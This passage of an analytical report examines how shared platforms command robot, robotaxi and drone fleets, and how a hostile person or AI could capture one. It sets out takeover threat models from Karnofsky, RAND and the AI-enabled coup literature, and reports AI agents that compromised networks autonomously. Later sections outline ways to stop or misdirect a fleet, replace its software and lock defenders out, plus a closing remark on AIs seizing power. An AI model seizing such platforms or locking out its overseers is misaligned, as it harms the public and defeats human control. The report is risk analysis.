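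These models are demanding to run on a robot's own processors. A data-center processor has about 29 times the memory bandwidth of a robot's processor from the same generation. The processors in Figure AI's humanoid robot Figure 02 can use half of its power. A good wireless network adds less than 5 milliseconds, while the models take tens or hundreds of milliseconds to choose a movement, so running them on a server can save more time than the network adds.

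The researchers tested ROSA on eight processors with up to 64 virtual robots, which replayed images from a real robot. Their most complex task, assembling a kit, used four models. One chose each movement, one planned the next steps after every ten movements, one checked for danger twice a second, and one checked progress every two seconds. A movement counted only if the answers arrived in time, and the limit for the model that chose movements was 200 milliseconds.

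With a separate processor for each model, eight processors could serve only two robots, which together completed 7.4 movements a second. With ROSA, the same hardware served 32 robots, which completed 89.4 movements a second. The paper's headline figure of 12.06 times the productivity comes from this comparison. The two robots with their own processors were individually faster, at 3.7 movements a second each against about 2.8, so ROSA's gain came from serving more robots.

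A faster server has limited value because the robot also needs time to move. The paper gives an upper limit on f, the number of movements per second:

f ≤ 1 / (t_act + l_1 + l_2 / H)

Here t_act is the time the robot takes to carry out a movement, l_1 is the wait for the model that chooses it, l_2 is the wait for the planner, and H is the number of movements per plan. In the tests t_act was 0.2 seconds, so a robot could make at most five movements a second even if the server responded instantly. With ROSA's median wait of 0.084 seconds, the limit falls to about 3.5, and the wait for the planner lowers it further.

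Sharing processors without good scheduling was much worse. With 32 robots, two simpler ways of dividing the same eight processors produced no timely movements, because the robots sent requests faster than the servers could answer. This is the same kind of threshold as in the earlier calculation for a robotaxi company's remote agents. ROSA avoids the overload by limiting how often each robot can send requests. This limit reduces output when there is spare capacity. With eight robots, dividing the processors equally gave 29.5 movements a second, compared with 23.9 for ROSA. ROSA's gain over other shared systems was at most 2.44 times.

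In the physical test, one robot arm put tools into a bucket using the full system. This shows that the design works, but not that it can run 32 real robots.

Jiang and colleagues propose keeping emergency stopping and the fastest control loop, which runs at 100 cycles a second or more, on the robot. If an answer is late, the robot can stop and ask again, and after several late answers in a row it calls a person. Spare processors with the models already loaded can take over from any that fail. The published experiments measured speed and did not include a network failure, so they did not test these fallbacks.

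ROSA would keep a maker's cloud out of the control loop, but it would give the factory's own servers more power than an ordinary dispatch platform. Whoever controlled those servers could choose how every arm moves, not just which job it does. The model that looks for people in danger runs on the same servers, so an intruder could also suppress its warnings, leaving only the protections inside each robot.

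### Coordinating without a center

Robots can also coordinate by communicating directly with each other. *The Three Dimensions of ROS 2 Middleware* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 studies of how robots exchange messages in ROS 2, the most widely used software framework for robots. An earlier version, ROS 1, relied on one central name server to help programs find each other. The developers of ROS 2 removed the server so that its failure couldn't stop the whole system.

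Removing the central coordinator left participants to find each other. In the usual setup, each participant has to discover every other one, so P participants need on the order of P² discovery messages. Going from 5 participants to 20 raises the number of introductions from 20 (5 × 4) to 380 (20 × 19). In one experiment that the review describes, the delay rose from about 5.5 milliseconds with 5 participants to 1,309 milliseconds with 20. With 25, almost 95 percent of the messages were lost.

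Designers can fix this by having robots register with a router, which cuts discovery traffic by 97 to 99.9 percent. But the router is a new single point of failure. If it breaks, programs on different computers may be unable to find each other, and in some setups all communication between them stops. Several routers reduce that risk, but then someone has to keep them consistent. Lee and colleagues conclude that no current design avoids both problems. One of the four authors works on Zenoh, a messaging system that uses such routers, so their case for routers deserves some caution, although the trade-off they describe is also a drawback of Zenoh.

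A router that only helps programs find each other can't dispatch a robot, but one that forwards all their messages might be able to forge an order unless the messages are signed. That kind of protection reduces the traffic a network can carry. In one set of tests, turning on full security and reliability cut it from about 70,000 packets a second to 14,000.

The penalty for operating without a central controller varies greatly with the task and the method. In simulations of 80 robots searching an area together, *AC-DC* (2026) needed 15.1 megabytes of messages, compared with 12.8 for an ideal central system and 120.4 and 276.8 for two other decentralized methods.

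Small groups of robots may even work faster without a central computer. *Socially Consistent Multi-Robot Navigation Using Decoupled Planning and Trajectory Coordination* (2026) tested how long real robots take to work out where their paths conflict. Every pair of robots must be checked, and five robots make ten pairs. A central computer checks all ten, while five robots that split the work check two each. Sharing the work improved the time by 55 percent with three robots and 78 percent with five.

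In *Acting on the Unseen* (2026), robots that chose jobs without exchanging messages achieved about 80 percent of what a central planner with full communication did. Most of the gap came from poor coordination within each round rather than from misjudging which robot suited which job. This could be a useful fallback if a site loses its central controller, though a warehouse with narrow corridors would probably lose far more than 20 percent.

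### Twenty sites and one shared version

Independent sites are much less likely to stop together. Suppose a company has the same number of robots at each of 20 sites, and that any control system has a 0.1 percent chance of being down in a given hour. If one central system runs all the sites, every robot stops with probability 0.001. If each site has its own system and they fail independently, all 20 are down together with probability

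0.001²⁰ = 10⁻⁶⁰

This will never happen in practice. But with 20 systems there is more to go wrong, and the chance that at least one site is down is

1 − 0.999²⁰ ≈ 0.02

On average, 0.1 percent of robots are out of service under either central or local control. Central control stops all sites at once for about 9 hours a year, while under local control there are about 173 hours a year when at least one site is down, usually only one. A company that can send work to its other sites would probably prefer local control.

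The 10⁻⁶⁰ depends entirely on the systems failing independently. If all 20 sites run the same software version, a single bug can stop all of them. Let q be the chance that a shared fault has stopped every site, and r the chance that a site is down for reasons of its own. Then the chance that all are down is

q + (1 − q) × r²⁰

Suppose only 1 percent of each site's downtime comes from the shared software, so q is 0.00001 and r is about 0.00099.

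| Arrangement | Average share of robots down | Chance that all are down | Chance that some site is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| One central system | 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.1% |
| 20 independent systems | 0.1% | 10⁻⁶⁰ | 2% |
| 20 systems, 1% of downtime shared | 0.1% | 0.00001 | 2% |

That small shared part makes a total stoppage 10⁵⁵ times more likely than with independent systems. A total stoppage is still 100 times less likely than with one central system, at about one hour in 11 years, so local control keeps a real advantage, though a far smaller one than the simple calculation suggests. A large-scale shared fault occurred in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers at organizations that otherwise had little to do with each other.

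A company can restore some independence by updating one site first and waiting before it updates the rest. This works for ordinary bugs but less well against sabotage, because an attacker can write a change that does nothing until every site has installed it.

The calculation also assumes that local systems are as reliable as the central one. If outages start equally often but take four times as long to fix because the expert has to travel, the robots lose four times as many hours.

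Similar arithmetic applies to break-ins. Suppose an intruder has a 10 percent chance each year of getting into any given system. With one central system, the chance of losing the whole fleet is 10 percent a year. With 20 independent sites, the intruder has an 88 percent chance of getting into at least one, but practically no chance of getting into all of them. If all 20 share a password, however, an intruder who steals it at the weakest site and can reach the other networks can take over the whole fleet. Twenty local systems with a shared password could therefore be more dangerous than one well-guarded central system.

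### How isolated an isolated network is

Managers often believe that their factory networks are more isolated than they are. Sean McGurk, who led the US Department of Homeland Security's cybersecurity operations center, told Congress in 2011 that his staff had assessed hundreds of industrial companies and had never found an operations network fully separated from the office network. On average, they found 11 direct connections. The figure is old and covers companies that run essential services such as power, not robot factories. But companies have since gained many more reasons to connect their equipment, including services like FANUC's.

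Standard designs for industrial networks include such connections on purpose. A diagram from ABB (2021), which makes robots and industrial control systems, arranges a plant in levels. The physical process and its local controllers are at the bottom, followed by supervision and operations management, the office network, and the cloud at the top. Firewalls separate the levels, but the diagram also includes remote access, security updates, off-site backup and ABB's own data-analysis software. An intruder would have to get through several firewalls, each of which allows some legitimate traffic through.

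ABB's *Infrastructure zones* sorts engineering, factory and laboratory systems into four grades of isolation: air-gapped, fully segregated, segregated and segregated-integrated. A company that calls its robots "isolated" could mean any of these, but only the air-gapped grade rules out a network connection.

People can carry malicious software across even a real air gap on USB drives or infected computers. The best-known case is Stuxnet, a program that damaged machinery at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz around 2009 and 2010. The plant's control computers had no internet connection, so the attackers let the program spread through USB drives and infected computers, probably including those of the plant's contractors. Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium, until some of them broke, while showing the operators normal readings. The Institute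 for Science and International Security, an American research group, estimated that it may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Experts widely attribute Stuxnet to the United States and Israel, neither of which has officially acknowledged it.

Stuxnet shows how hard it is to attack an air-gapped plant, although it is often cited as proof that air gaps don't work. The attackers could not steer the program remotely once it was inside the plant, so it had to carry its instructions and recognize the right equipment on its own. Building it took detailed knowledge of Natanz and probably years of work by a government. Someone who took over a manufacturer's cloud could instead watch what the machines do and change their orders during the attack. An air gap would stop most intruders who lack a government's resources, and an attacker who had them would have to start again at the next plant.

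Isolation can also hide a fault. The operators at Natanz had to replace broken centrifuges without knowing why they were failing. A security company in Belarus discovered Stuxnet in June 2010, after it had spread beyond the plant and a customer in Iran complained that computers kept restarting. An isolated factory could have the same difficulty with an ordinary robot defect. If a gear wears out too fast at 50 factories that share no data, each may see a single breakdown that looks like bad luck, while a robot maker with data from all 50 would see a pattern.

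A site can get part of this benefit by sending out diagnostic data but accepting no orders from outside, ideally using a device that lets data pass only outward. The maker could then spot a fault but not repair it remotely. Someone at the site would still have to carry in the corrected software, by much the same route that Stuxnet took.

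## What a captured platform would give a hostile person or AI

Several writers on AI risk warn that an AI, or a person using one, could turn robots and vehicles against their owners. Applied to fleet platforms, the argument rests on five claims:

1. Robots, driverless cars and drones are numerous and can do useful physical work.
2. A few platforms command most of them.
3. A capable attacker can gain control of a platform.
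4. The machines will obey harmful commands.
5. The defenders can't take control back in time.

The argument requires all five claims to be true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones above it, the chance that all five are true would be about 33 percent (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). But much weaker versions of these claims are enough for some goals. Four cars can block a four-lane road, while doing the work of a port's staff would take thousands of machines with hands.

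### Robots in arguments about AI takeover

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, makes the broadest version of the argument in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay on his blog Cold Takes. He assumes for the sake of argument that AI systems with roughly human abilities coordinate against humanity, and estimates that whoever trained the first such system could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies of it for a year. He adds that people might by then have put AIs in charge of many cars, robots and military drones. The AIs could also work with people to build robots with hidden back doors, or break into enough computers to disable or control most other people's equipment.

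Karnofsky doesn't explain how AIs with access to a company's servers could send commands that a particular machine would accept, or how a warehouse robot would be useful in a war. His conclusion doesn't depend on the use of robots, because he thinks AIs could also recruit human allies, earn money and develop weapons.

His estimate of the number of AI copies matters more for fleet platforms than his remarks about robots, because no one person could steer thousands of captured machines at once. An AI with several hundred million copies could assign one to each of Amazon's million robots and use less than 1 percent of its copies.

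In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, imagines a powerful AI that has no body but can control existing robots and laboratory equipment through a computer. A hostile employee at a keyboard could do that too, so the description doesn't specify which commands the equipment would accept.

In the work closest to this subject, *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) at RAND, an American research organization, warn that millions of robots might be "a software update away" from serving an adversary. In their most detailed scenario, robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to oil and gas tanks around the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while other vehicles block the highways and railways. The paper doesn't explain who would obtain and load the explosives. A robotaxi can't do that, so the attacker would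 need human helpers or robots with capable hands.

RAND's worst case requires mobile robots with dexterous hands and enough on-board computing to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. Few machines in today's large fleets come close to meeting these requirements. Vermeer and colleagues also think that robots' benefits will outweigh their risks in most settings, and that existing security practices could reduce the risks if companies applied them properly.

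*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) focuses more on people who use AI to seize power. People seizing power have always needed many others to cooperate, including soldiers who might refuse. Military robots could remove that check if they were loyal to one leader, either openly or through a secret loyalty trained into them. Past coups have succeeded with only a few battalions, so the robot force wouldn't have to be large. The argument is mainly about military machines and doesn't show that a fleet of robotaxis or delivery robots could replace the battalions.

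Vermeer has also written more skeptically about human extinction, arguing in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that AI could not easily cause it. A RAND report examined nuclear war, pandemics and deliberate heating of the climate as possible routes to extinction. According to The Sociable, a technology news site, the report concluded that to make any of these a true extinction threat, an AI would need to aim for extinction, control key physical systems, operate without human maintainers, and be able to persuade or deceive people. Robots would matter for the second and third requirements. But causing extinction is far harder than paralyzing a city's roads, so doubts about extinction offer little reassurance about a captured fleet.

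### Getting into a platform

There is little doubt that the machines are numerous, but whether few platforms command them depends on which layer of command one counts.

The evidence that an attacker could get in became much stronger in 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, with strong security controls and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models compromised the network without human help in every run they completed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. Constantin (2026) reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, at a median cost of $168.

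The conditions favored the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended. A real security team might have noticed and stopped the intrusion. Someone using the public version of either model would also have to get past its safeguards, but an attacker can remove the safeguards from models with downloadable weights. In 2025 these models were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones in AISI's tests. The gap later narrowed, although AISI cautions that this doesn't predict how soon downloadable models will match the latest advances.

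Zero Energy was also a company network, not a fleet platform. An intruder in a robotaxi company's office network would still have to reach the servers that command the cars and get an account or key those servers accept. An earlier AISI test came closer to machinery by simulating an attack on an industrial control system. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed that attack in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

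Results on real products are less dramatic. The security company Irregular tests whether models can find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 63 percent of the Easy challenges, 30 percent of the Medium ones and 39 percent of the Hard ones, but none in the top category, Elite. (The difficulty labels are evidently rough, since the model did better on Hard than on Medium.) The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had solved between 14 and 17 percent in each of the three lower categories. A well-defended platform might still keep out a model like GPT-6 Astra, but a platform that was safe against GPT-5.6 Sol may no longer be secure.

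Cheap attacks also weaken the protection of having separate sites. Attacking 300 independent warehouses at $168 each would cost about $50,000, and AI agents could attack them all at once. The actual cost would be higher, because real sites have defenders and many attempts would fail. Someone would still have to carry the attack into air-gapped sites.

*How one hacker used AI agents and a few thousand dollars* (Satter, 2026) reports that a Chinese-speaking hacker used AI agents to break into the websites of more than 100 companies, including the farm-equipment maker Deere and the appliance maker SharkNinja. *Hackare lät AI-agenter bryta sig in hos över 100 bolag* (Colliander, 2026) reports that each successful break-in cost about $50 and that the agents attacked over 1,200 websites, so roughly one in twelve attempts worked.

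The campaign mainly targeted online shops. Deere and SharkNinja both sell machines that connect to company servers, but getting into a company's website does not by itself give access to those servers. Modern Robotics' *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reported that a separate flaw in some Shark robot vacuums let strangers control other people's machines.

There seems to be no public report from autumn 2026 of an AI agent inside a real fleet platform. That is only weak evidence that no agent has broken into one, because companies don't always disclose break-ins and may not notice them. PBS News' *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (2026) describes agents that have hacked systems without human supervision, so such an attack would not need a person to direct it.

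### What an intruder could do with a warehouse

Suppose a single dispatch server directs 1,000 robots that carry 10,000 shelves to workers in a warehouse. An intruder in that server could stop the fleet, misdirect it with ordinary commands, or replace the robots' software.

Stopping the fleet is the easiest attack, because the intruder only has to crash the server or block its messages. If each robot drives at 1.5 meters per second and has up to 30 meters left of the route the server has cleared it to drive, the whole fleet stops within about 20 seconds. The robots' safety systems don't prevent this, since they are designed to stop the robot when something goes wrong. The warehouse can start again once its staff have a clean server running.

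To misdirect the robots, the intruder needs an account that can send valid orders and some knowledge of the building. The intruder could then crowd the robots into narrow corridors, or alter the records while having the robots put shelves in the wrong places. If each robot moves ten shelves an hour, all 10,000 shelves could be out of place in an hour. Checking them by hand at two minutes each would take 333 hours of work, or most of a shift for 50 people, so the disruption would last well after the staff had removed the intruder.

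Replacing the robots' software is the hardest attack if they accept only updates with the maker's digital signature, because the intruder would have to steal the signing key or alter an update before the maker signs it. The new software could remove speed limits and obstacle avoidance that exist only in ordinary code, though a separate safety circuit might still stop the robot. To repair the fleet, technicians might have to reinstall the software by cable, which would take 250 hours of work for 1,000 robots at 15 minutes each.

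The same three harms look different in other fleets:

| | Warehouse robots | Robotaxis | Drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping the fleet | No deliveries to workers | Blocked roads and delayed ambulances | Canceled flights, with drones in the air returning or landing |
| Misdirecting it | Jams and misplaced stock | Cars gather in one place or stay away from another | Unwanted flights within battery range |
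| Replacing its software | Possible collisions inside the building | Possible collisions at street speed | Flights that ignore restricted zones or obstacles |

An intruder who controlled the warehouse's robots could hold the warehouse for ransom, but would find it very hard to use the robots for anything else. The robots can only move shelves, and new software can't give them arms. They also depend on a flat floor, the site's network and its chargers. If they left the building, many would get stuck at the first curb and the rest would run out of power.

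### Limits on the machines

On-board safety systems are one reason to doubt that machines would carry out harmful commands. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls the physical layer of sensors, motors and power supply the last line of defense against physical harm, and recommends hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands. These safeguards would help most against new software that drives a robot into people, but would do little against an order that is safe to carry out but harmful in its effect, such as parking in front of a fire station. They are also harder to design for a car than for a factory robot, because a factory can cap its robots at a low speed, while a car has to drive at 25 miles per hour on some roads and 65 on others.

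Most machines are also too specialized to be much use to an attacker. Vermeer and colleagues agree that a hacked Roomba can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid, so they argue that makers should give each robot only the features its job requires. The objection will weaken if humanoid robots become common, which is increasingly feasible within a decade, according to a report they cite.

Vermeer and colleagues also suggest that a robot without enough on-board computing to run an AGI model would be less useful to an attacker who has such a model. That may offer less protection than they expect, because an attacker who captured shared servers like ROSA's would get the computing power along with the robots.

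Robots also depend on people to clean, repair and often charge them. Suppose each robot runs for an average of 1,000 hours before a fault that only a person can fix, and faults happen at random. If nobody helps, the share still working after t hours is

e^(−t/1000)

About 49 percent of the robots would still be working after 30 days and 12 percent after 90. An attacker would not need repairs to block roads for an afternoon, but an AI that wanted to hold territory or run factories without people would need robots that could repair each other, which today's fleets can't do.

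Vermeer and colleagues point out that if robots take over much of the infrastructure repair work, too few trained people may be left to restore services after an attack.

### How an attacker could lock out the defender

Operators can usually shut their fleets down, and the fastest way is through the same platform an attacker would want. A defender can use it to stop machines, close areas, cancel stolen accounts and send out clean software. DJI and Yarbo both used their central systems to fix the flaws that researchers had found. A platform could also help against an infection that spreads directly between robots, by showing which robots are behaving oddly and keeping the others away from them.

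Whether an attacker can keep control depends on which account they hold. An administrator can cancel a stolen dispatch account within minutes, but an attacker with an administrator's account could cancel the defenders' accounts first. In a VDA 5050 warehouse, the attacker might also be able to make the robots reject the real server by using the command that installs new certificates and keys. Replacing the robots' software could lock the defenders out more firmly, because the new version could refuse all later updates.

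The defender would then need a way to stop the machines without going through the platform. Warehouse staff can press emergency-stop buttons, switch off the Wi-Fi or cut power to the chargers. If 20 people each stopped one robot a minute, they could stop 1,000 in 50 minutes. A robotaxi fleet is much harder to reach. If 100 field workers each needed half an hour per car, they would take about 22 hours to stop Waymo's 4,488 cars. The last claim in the argument, that defenders can't regain control in time, is therefore more plausible for a fleet spread across several cities than for one inside a building.

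Cutting the network would be quicker, but it only works if the machines stop when they lose contact. China's new standard may require cars to cope better without a link. Such cars would cause fewer traffic jams in an outage, but might be harder to stop if a captured platform had already sent them bad orders. Cutting the network also stops all the cars that depend on it, including those that received no bad orders, and that may be the disruption the attacker wanted.

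Vermeer and colleagues propose several independent ways to control robots: an encrypted channel for authorized human controllers, receivers that obey a shutdown signal, and receivers that keep robots away from sensitive sites. These would help a defender who had lost control of the main platform. But if robots of every make obeyed the same shutdown signal, anyone who captured it could stop all of them. If the signal could only stop machines, it would be a less dangerous control point than a dispatch platform, but stopping them could still block a city's roads.

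They also suggest letting robots receive software only by cable at authorized charging stations. This would prevent an attacker from changing a robot's software while it was working, and would give staff some time to notice a bad update. It would help less if the stations got their updates from the captured platform, because a fleet that charged every day would then have the attacker's software within a day.

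A platform could reduce the risk of a lockout by letting many employees stop the fleet but requiring two people, using separate accounts, to approve an update or a change of keys. The drawback is that more people could then stop the fleet by mistake or out of malice.

### When the owner or a government is the attacker

A platform's lawful owner doesn't have to break in or lock out defenders. The owner also has the signing keys, so could easily replace even the software. In 2017, DJI openly threatened to ground customers' drones for a safety reason, but a company could use the same kind of power to punish a customer or favor a political ally.

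A government could get these powers by ordering a company to use them. California's rule on emergency closures is sensible for a fire, but officials could misuse it to keep robotaxis away from a protest. Tesla's remote staff can lock a car's doors and change its destination, so a government that compelled them might be able to send a passenger to a police station. This would be a serious abuse even if it involved only one car at a time.

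Employees who receive such an order can refuse it or tell a journalist, and a company can challenge it in court. These checks are weaker when few people are involved, so the argument of Davidson and colleagues applies to civilian fleets as well as armies. If a command to thousands of cars needs ten people to carry it out, any of them might object. An AI system could carry out the same command on one person's instruction, and nobody else may know about it until the cars move.

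A comment in the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups* argues that someone attempting an AI-enabled coup would probably make it very easy for AI systems with goals of their own to seize power instead. The coup leader would have to trust the AI to carry out the coup and couldn't easily use people to keep the AI under control.
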